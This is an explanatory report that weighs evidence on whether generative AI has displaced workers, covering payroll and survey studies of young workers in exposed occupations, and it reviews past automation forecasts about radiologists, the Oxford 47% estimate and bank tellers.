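Hartley and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to generative AI, rather than asking anyone what caused job losses. They checked whether job advertisements fell or layoffs rose as use of the technology spread. Advertisements fell slightly more in the more exposed occupations, and slightly more people there lost their jobs, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out displacement on anything like the scale of the public warnings, but not to rule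 out 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years, which is far too few for this method to detect.

Workers fear much larger job losses. In the same study, the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, and those who used it at work put it at 25%. Taken literally, 20% would mean about 34 million people. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason within one year at 13%, so even allowing for the longer period, the estimate for AI alone comes close to the earlier one for all causes. Workers who use AI more give higher estimates, even within the same broad occupation, and ten more hours of use a week goes with an estimate 3.2 points higher. Heavy users may have noticed something that the employment data don't yet show, or they may be overrating a tool that impresses them. Hartley and colleagues first asked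 all workers, including those who don't use AI, in March 2026, so the 20% can be compared with actual job losses from March 2028.

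## Employment across the economy and the hiring of young workers

A firm's records show whom it employs, but not what happens to the people it doesn't hire, who may find similar work elsewhere, take a worse job or stop looking. Researchers need data on the whole labour market to follow them. Through mid-2026, those data show no broad fall in employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. However, employment in those jobs has weakened among people aged 22 to 25, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

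### Tests for broad displacement

If AI were taking over whole occupations, the mix of jobs that Americans do would be changing unusually fast. Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tested this by comparing each month's mix with the mix in November 2022. According to Friedman, a blogger who criticised the study, they built a dissimilarity index from the Current Population Survey. This index adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, counting falls as well as rises, and halves the total. If clerks fall from 5% of workers to 3% and nurses rise from 2% to 4%, the index is 2, meaning that 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

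Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* found that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and of the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and the unemployed were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. A later Brookings review found that change had not accelerated since ChatGPT, and that it was faster in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were moving from farms to factories and offices. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports similar results from Yale's tracker and adds that AI had changed the content of jobs more than it had eliminated them.

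The researchers wrote that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". However, it could also miss fairly large job losses. The number of customer service representatives fell by about 284,000 in the three years to May 2025, and that loss is a little under 0.2% of all American jobs. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the index would rise by only about 0.2 points. The index also adds up random survey errors in the measured shares of hundreds of small occupations, along with the real changes. Because it compares shares, it would not move if AI cut every occupation by 5%. Friedman objects that such data can't show changes within jobs, but this matters much less for counting displacement than for studying work, since people whose jobs have changed still have them.

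Unemployment rates provide another test. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) until August 2025, co-wrote *What is really happening to jobs?* for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). It divides workers in the CPS into five groups by their occupation's exposure to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Layoffs caused by AI should have raised the most exposed group's rate by more, so the labour market appears to have weakened generally.

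The comparison would miss a modest number of layoffs, though. If each fifth contains about 34 million people, it takes 340,000 more unemployed people to raise a group's unemployment rate by one point. Companies have attributed about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI. If all of those workers came from the most exposed fifth and each took six months to find work, about 30,000 would be unemployed at any time, which would add less than 0.1 points to the group's rate. The true number could be several times higher without visibly changing the comparison. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the five groups exclude graduates who have never worked, who are among the people a freeze on junior hiring would hurt most.

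In a 2026 conference paper, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs. They compared 85 groups of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, treating greater exposure as a larger dose of AI, and converted exposure into the share of workers they would expect to use AI. For every ten-percentage-point increase in expected use, advertisements fell by 2.7%, and the monthly chance of going from a job to unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a normal level of about 1.1%.

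The study's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of up to about 8% in job advertisements and a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly chance of unemployment. A rise that large would be a third of the normal rate, and over a year it would put roughly 4 more workers in every 100 out of a job, at least for a while. A serious problem in the most exposed occupations therefore remains possible. The advertisement data also stop in February 2025, before AI agents came into wide use.

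When Hartley and colleagues replaced the OpenAI study's exposure scores with Anthropic's, which draw on what people do with Claude, they did find a statistically significant fall in job advertisements, of 11% for every ten points of expected use. They distrust this result because companies that need to cut costs may be the first to try AI, in which case financial pressure would explain both the AI use and the missing advertisements. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. The OpenAI scores, which they prefer, rest on judgments about AI from early 2023 and give little information about which jobs today's models affect.

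The BLS figures on occupations look worse for exposed workers. The 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as likely to be affected by AI have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026). If they had grown at the same rate as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Gizmodo reported a 1.6% fall excluding medical secretaries, a fast-growing occupation, which makes the shortfall more than 200,000.

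Leaving out medical secretaries is defensible, because their growth comes from health care and hides losses in the group's other occupations. But customer service representatives account for nearly all of those losses, so the figures are evidence of displacement in customer support and weak evidence of it in the rest of the group.

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern in several countries, with losses in a few areas and little change elsewhere (PYMNTS, *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, 2026; the Chinese news site ifeng, drawing on CNBC). Since the second half of 2022, hiring had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI automation, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. Outside the United States, employment in the information and communication industry was still near or above its long-term trend. Call centre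 employment was far below trend, by 39% in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, and employment in software publishing, management consulting and advertising was moving in the same direction.

The 39% figure is much larger than the 9.9% fall in American customer service representatives, partly because it covers only specialist call-centre companies, while most representatives work for retailers, banks and insurers. The specialist companies also lose jobs at home when clients move contracts abroad, to Manila for example. The 39% is also a gap from trend, which grows the further the trend is extended.

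Goldman also compared more than 800 occupations and found that ten extra points of AI exposure reduced annual hiring growth by only 0.1 percentage points in the United States, France and Canada. For entry-level workers, the reduction was more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia. The bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services. Yet companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI that month, a quarter of the monthly average since May 2023. If the effects are spreading, it is not mainly through layoffs that companies blame on AI.

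### Canaries in the coal mine

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, that generative AI had begun to affect entry-level employment. Their study of young workers has become the most disputed evidence in the field.

The researchers used payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They kept only firms present in the records every month from January 2021, so that ADP gaining or losing a client would not look like a change in employment. That left between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month. They matched job titles to occupations, and where they could, they filled in the roughly 30% of titles that were missing from the same person's other records. They ranked the occupations by β, the OpenAI study's middle measure of exposure, divided them into five groups, and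 tracked the number of workers of each age in each group.

In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that between November 2022 and June 2026 the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, shows the same split by age among software developers and customer service representatives. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, the youngest group grew fastest.

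#### From 13% to 16% to 19%

In a separate calculation, the study compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month, allowing for each firm's usual mix of jobs. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's young workers equally. For example, if a software company loses customers and halves its recruitment, the raw data would show a fall in exposed jobs unrelated to AI, because most of its young staff are developers. After this adjustment, the first version of the study found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed fifth, using data up to July 2025. The November 2025 version, with data up to September, put the decline at 16%.

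Even the 16% may be slightly too high. The November text gives the result as 15 log points, which converts to a fall of about 14%. The same gap is 16% when measured as the least exposed group's lead over the most exposed group.

The 19% estimate uses no firm-level controls, unlike the 13% and 16% estimates, so the three don't form a series. Without the controls, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer this simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. It is easier to check, but it includes the company-level shocks that the controls were meant to remove. The controlled estimates have become less reliable. After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, these estimates still pointed downwards but varied more with the sample and the specification. The 16% estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed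 in November 2025.

#### How the gap opened

The gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations comes from slower hiring, not faster departures. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022, and young people's departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same pattern in online CVs, where a drop in junior hiring explained most of the fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. The two studies use independent data, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that young people's employment lagged because of slower hiring, but much weaker evidence of why hiring slowed.

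Researchers have cited a study of unemployment benefit claims in California for different findings about layoffs. Hartley and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their finding that layoffs did not rise, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it for suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. They could both be right if the rise is confined to that group.

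Young workers' employment seems to depend on how people use AI in their occupation. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation above average. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Collaborative use was associated with no decline among young workers and slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior staff and helping senior ones. But the classification is based on one company's users, and coding dominates their conversations according to Brookings, so it may partly identify occupations that resemble programming.

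The decline is also largest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed young workers, and smallest where they use it least. States with heavy Claude use probably also have large technology industries, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in technology hiring.

### Objections to the study, and the replies

Critics have proposed several other reasons why young people lost ground in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect, such as how easily people can do the job from home. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges show roughly where the true figure could lie given sampling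 error.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

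Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, and the payroll data also show a fall before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. Their position relative to young workers in the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 points from its level in 2018 and 2019 to a peak in mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the drop only undid the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and that the other 17 took the relative position well below its pre-pandemic level. If the drop were only the end of the boom, it should have stopped at that level.

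The reply is more convincing against a simple return to normal than against a longer-term decline in demand for junior office workers that the pandemic interrupted. In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that with firm-level controls the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other causes. The later date makes AI a more plausible explanation of the recent falls, because few firms had done much with the technology in 2023. But the headline gap of 19% starts in November 2022, so it includes losses that the three economists don't attribute to AI alone.

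Higher interest rates could explain the gap, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, are mostly not the ones exposed to AI, and that controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies that depended on cheap funding.

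Technology companies recruited heavily in 2021 and then stopped. Software developers' recent prospects fit a slump better than lasting displacement, since SIEPR notes that advertisements for developers have grown faster than those for other jobs over the past year. But over-hiring in technology can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Over-hiring elsewhere could still contribute, since firms in every industry recruited office staff during the boom. The firm-level controls don't remove this effect if a company later stops hiring analysts but keeps hiring drivers, because that freeze affects only its exposed jobs.

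**Remote work.** New recruits learn more slowly when their colleagues work from home, which makes them less valuable to employers. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring disappears after adjusting for remote work. In the payroll data, most of the gap remains after this adjustment. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow Lambert and Schindler's method and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. One difference is that the payroll study identifies juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler identify them by job title.

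Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and adding the other controls makes it statistically insignificant. The larger estimate is better if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, because controlling for degrees then removes part of AI's real effect, but the smaller one is better if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so weaker graduates probably don't explain all of it.

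Torsten Slok of Apollo attributes young people's troubles to an economy in which firms neither hire nor fire (Fortune, 2026). Even a hiring freeze that affected all jobs equally would hurt young people most. It would also reduce employment at ages 22 to 25 more in AI-exposed occupations, because more of their recruits arrive after college. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away". That is true, but the effects of a long freeze would last too. Stronger evidence against Slok's explanation is that a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations exists among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree, where recruits arrive at more similar ages.

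Some recent figures favour Slok because they show a weak labour market even in jobs AI can't do, so less of young workers' employment problem can be due to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment in the least exposed occupations fell by 3.6% for young women over the past year and rose by only 1.1% for young men. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, puts employment growth for all ages in the year to July at 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed.

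#### Whether the gap is as large elsewhere

The study follows one company's clients, and the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment among young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is not distinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at about 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The two sources conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to count immigrants. Another part may come from the study's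 exclusion of new firms, which could be hiring people whom established firms turn away.

Customer support is another sign that ADP's long-standing clients aren't typical. The number of representatives over 30 in the dashboard has grown since ChatGPT's release, but the occupation lost nearly a tenth of its jobs nationally in three years.

Goldman's estimates also imply a smaller effect. In those estimates, every ten points of exposure goes with 0.2 points less annual growth in entry-level hiring. In an American occupation with 40 more points of exposure than another, entry-level hiring would therefore fall behind by 0.8% a year, or about 3% since ChatGPT's release, compared with 18 or 19% in the payroll data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Goldman's is a minimum and measures hiring growth, but the gap is large. In Denmark, young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground,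 but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots did not drive the fall.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revision, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause. A reasonable reading is that AI explains some of the gap since 2024, probably less than half of the 19%, and more in office services than elsewhere. The estimate halves after allowing for education, and the losses before 2024 and the household survey also point to a lower figure. But the gap has widened steadily and is linked to tasks handed over to AI, so AI is unlikely to have had no effect.

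### Missing hires and low unemployment

Total employment hardly shows the gap, partly because young workers are a small part of the economy. They held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample of 4.6 million workers in November 2022, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% gap among young workers in those groups comes to about 40,000 missing jobs, or 0.9% of the sample. If the whole country were like the sample, that would be 1.4 million jobs. If the household survey is more accurate, the number is about a sixth of that, or roughly 240,000.

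The unemployment rate also barely reacts when firms open fewer jobs, because not opening a job doesn't immediately put anyone out of work. Suppose 100 graduates would have found office jobs and 20 of them don't. If 12 take work in shops or hospitals, 4 go back to college and 4 keep looking, only the last 4 count as unemployed. The losses then appear in pay and in the kind of work people do.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues may have found almost no effect on base pay because they compared people who had jobs in exposed occupations, while the Census paper followed graduates into whatever jobs they took. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates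 at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, which is about twice the rise for exposed workers in general.

Irwin and Brown (2026) reported the largest estimate of missing jobs in *1m+ missing jobs*, published by Axios in November. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

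The 1.5 million is an upper limit on AI's effect, and the true effect is probably much smaller. It is based on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, but the American workforce shrank by a million in the past year, and fewer workers would mean fewer jobs of every kind. The count of actual losses starts in April 2023, near the end of the hiring boom, so it includes jobs lost as that boom reversed. The researchers list interest rates and pandemic hiring as other possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In the year to June, the entry-level share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. However, that average includes the boom years, which makes the later fall look larger.

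Even a gap of 1.5 million would not necessarily push unemployment to an alarming level. If every missing worker were looking for a job, they would join the roughly 6.8 million people already unemployed, and the rate would rise from 4.0% to about 4.9%. If one in five were looking, as in the example of the graduates, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

AI has also created jobs, mostly through companies' spending on it. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, Fortune reported in December. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI, and about a fifth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. If AI caused a quarter of those missing jobs, the gain in construction alone would almost offset that loss in the national total.

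The job gains and losses fall on different people. A history graduate who can't find an office job can't quickly become a data-centre electrician, and the building sites may be a thousand miles away. The construction jobs also depend on continued investment and end when the buildings are finished, while entry-level jobs that firms have learned to do without may never come back. The construction jobs count towards a forecast of net employment but not towards one of white-collar employment. Strong total employment in 2026 might not last if AI spending falls.

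### What the data can't show

The most dramatic outcomes have not occurred so far. A 10% unemployment rate would require more than 10 million additional people to be out of work and looking for a job. Every estimate of missing or lost jobs here is far smaller, and unemployment rates have risen together for the most and least exposed workers. The number of entry-level white-collar jobs has not fallen by half either. In the payroll data, which show the largest losses, the number of young people in the most exposed occupations is down by about a tenth.

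Most of the tests could still miss the displacement of several hundred thousand people, particularly if it happened through reduced hiring. The national surveys are too small to follow young workers in single occupations, and the payroll data that can do so are not representative. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that natural disasters, seasonal patterns and other economic disruptions move both the unemployment rate and unemployment benefit claims. Changes of that size make it hard to detect an effect made up of small contributions from many workplaces.

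The evidence is also limited because there has been no recession since ChatGPT's release. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs, who helped write Goldman's 2023 estimate of 300 million exposed jobs, has found that companies tend to save layoffs due to automation for downturns. Managers who need fewer people may rely on attrition or delay cuts while business is good, then make them all at once when profits fall. Goldman now estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11, or about 9%, compared with the 7% of American jobs that its 2023 paper counted as likely to be replaced.

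If Briggs is right, four years without mass layoffs are weaker evidence about the next four than they seem. Forecasters should still give the record some weight, because firms have had time to cut staff and mostly haven't, but they should expect the effect to arrive unevenly. A recession would make the cuts easier to see, but it would also make it harder to tell whether AI caused them, because companies lay people off in every recession and many would blame AI whether or not it was the reason.

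## How earlier automation forecasts went wrong

Four years is a short time to judge a forecast about jobs. Some older automation forecasts are ten to sixty years old, which is long enough to see where they failed. They failed at different steps in their reasoning, and one that looked completely wrong for more than thirty years has since begun to look half right.

### Simon's machines

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review. By 1985, they still couldn't. Software that could write a passable letter or a working program from an ordinary request reached the public only in 2022, and machines still can't do much of the physical work that people do.

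Simon had been making such claims for years. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post about the lecture, remarks on how much these two well-informed researchers expected within about ten years, including a computer world chess champion, which took forty years. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation that reviewed past AI forecasts, suggests that some early researchers were optimistic because they thought it would be fairly easy to learn how the human mind works.

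Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he did not forecast mass unemployment. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes economist Robert Heilbroner's review of one of Simon's books. Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, and was sure families would find uses for the money. Heilbroner thought demand would reach a limit as incomes kept doubling. Their disagreement was never tested because the machines didn't arrive.

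### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and ten years have now passed.

Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the talk, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could do the diagnostic work, but whether hospitals should stop training radiologists depended on many things outside his expertise.

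The prediction has held up well. Only 25 AI radiology devices were on the American market in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). By December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 76% of them (nearly 1,100) for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The American College of Radiology lists just over 500 imaging products, probably because the two counts treat updated versions and discontinued products differently. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists, but will change their jobs* reports that AI has matched or exceeded the performance of human physicians.

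The advice has held up badly. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and Chicago Booth Review describes a persistent shortage, with some hospitals more than a month behind on scans. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice starting in 2017, at roughly 1,000 places a year, there would now be several thousand fewer radiologists.

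Hinton wrongly predicted the future of radiologists' jobs from one of their tasks, reading scans. Radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to other doctors and sign the report. Demand for scans rose too, partly because the population is ageing. Some of the software was never meant to save labour. Prashant Warier, who founded the imaging company Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that its selling point was "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload". Finding more disease early may even create work.

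The advice could still prove right, since someone who started training in 2016 could be working in the 2050s. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists should grow by at least 26% over three decades, which is less than 1% a year. If scans increased no faster than that, AI that cut the labour per scan by about a fifth would remove the need for extra radiologists.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

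The most cited automation estimate before generative AI came from two Oxford researchers, an economist and a machine learning specialist. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put about 47% of American employment "at risk" from computers. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed how they got there:

1. At a workshop, they and a group of machine learning researchers looked at the official task descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation automatable if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. Thirty-seven passed.
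2. They chose nine occupational characteristics from O*NET, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent three "bottlenecks" that they thought would hold automation back: handling objects, creativity and social skill.
3. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the labels from the nine characteristics, and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability.
4. They counted everybody in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

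A probability of 0.9 means that, judging by the nine characteristics, the workshop would probably have called the occupation automatable. It doesn't mean that a worker has a 90% chance of losing their job.

The 47% is therefore only as reliable as the labels and the cut-off. Coelli and Borland found that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64% of workers at high risk, and one of 0.9 only 31%. They also question some labels. Experts at the workshop labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The model's scores sometimes conflicted with the experts' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that the experts labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. The model also tended to give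 higher scores to occupations that need more manual dexterity, although dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation.

Frey and Osborne wrote in the later journal version that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They looked at what was technically possible "over some unspecified number of years". But they also suggested "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that the occupations with high scores were likely to go "relatively soon". This gave readers some encouragement to treat the 47% as a forecast, as readers of Goldman Sachs' 300 million figure had ten years later. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey were still explaining how to interpret the 47%.

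#### From 47% to 9%

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn object that the estimate treats occupations as single units, when even high-risk ones often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to the Oxford scores, and calculated a risk for each worker. By this method, only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Hyee summarises a later study of the same general kind, which estimated 10% for the United States and 14% across the countries it covered.

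Coelli and Borland think most of the difference between the 47% and 9% estimates comes from coarse data, so it would be a mistake to treat 9% as a correction of 47%. The survey behind the 9% estimate sorts workers into only 39 occupational groups. If half the workers in a group should score 95% and the other half 5%, but the data don't distinguish them, everyone gets about 50% and nobody crosses the 70% line. This averaging reduces the number of high-risk jobs even if no job is any safer. Both estimates also measure only exposure.

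#### What happened to the riskiest occupations

Researchers have since checked the scores against employment. Coelli and Borland used almost all 702 occupations. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, an OECD study, covered 21 countries over about a decade. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched 70 American occupations in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper.

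| Study | Period | High risk | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | +7% | +11% (all others) |
| OECD, 21 countries | about a decade from 2012 | +6% | +18% (low risk) |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low risk) |

The Oxford ranking had some predictive value, since high-risk jobs did worse every time. But those jobs did not vanish. In the OECD countries, employment in them ended the decade about 10% lower than if it had grown as fast as in low-risk jobs, and automation may not explain all of that gap. Economists also had a simpler method, grouping jobs by broad type of work, that worked at least as well. Coelli and Borland found that routine office jobs grew by about 1% in five years, while other broad types of work grew by 11% or 12%. Once they accounted for this difference, the Oxford scores added no predictive value.

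The scores are a poor guide to what happens in any single occupation. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), from a technology policy think tank, notes that employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Telemarketers and fashion models both had scores of 98% or 99%. Between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues, the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of models rose by 131%. The 3% average fall in their table of high-risk jobs counts every occupation equally, whatever its size. Without the models, it would be about 6%.

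### Cash machines and bank tellers

In 1973, *The New York Times* reported that cash machines might replace up to 75% of bank tellers, according to *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post by the banking software company MX. Teller jobs instead doubled, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in the 2000s, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

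Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) gives the standard explanation of why cash machines did not eliminate bank teller jobs. The machines cut the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial products, which machines could not do.

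The bank teller example is a little weaker than its reputation suggests. With 13 tellers per branch and 43% more urban branches, the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7%, so new branches would have made up for most of the lost work but not all of it. Something else, such as growth outside the cities, must have kept the national total from falling.

Then teller jobs did fall.

| Year | Teller jobs in the United States |
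|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Vanguard's chief economist, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that mobile phones automated the whole trip to the bank, while cash machines had automated one task. In 2007, 36% of customers said they banked mainly at a branch, and by 2025 only 9% did. The Richmond Fed counts more than 90,000 branches at the peak around 2010, and the number has fallen by roughly 20,000 since. Tellers per branch also kept falling, from about six to fewer than five based on those totals. Teller jobs had been protected because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them, but this stopped once customers no longer wanted to visit.

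By 2025 the 1973 forecast was hard to call simply wrong, although it would have looked like a total failure in 2007. There were still more tellers in 2025 than in 1970, but the economy had more than twice as many jobs, so tellers' share of employment had roughly halved. That fall was smaller than the 75% forecast, and phones probably caused more of it than cash machines did.

### Forecasts that expected too little change

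The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the opposite mistake about tellers. In an edition of *Tellers* covering 2006 to 2016, it projected that teller jobs would grow by 13% to 689,000 because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. By 2010, teller jobs had instead fallen by 8%. The Bureau then projected a 1% rise to 567,300 by 2020, while noting that mobile and online banking would reduce demand. It had identified the right cause but badly underestimated its effect. By 2025, there were 40% fewer tellers than it had projected for 2020.

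Forecasts may again be underestimating the decline in bank teller jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects that teller jobs will fall by 13% between 2025 and 2035. They shrank by about 3.3% a year from 2010 to 2025, and another ten years at that pace would reduce them by 28%.

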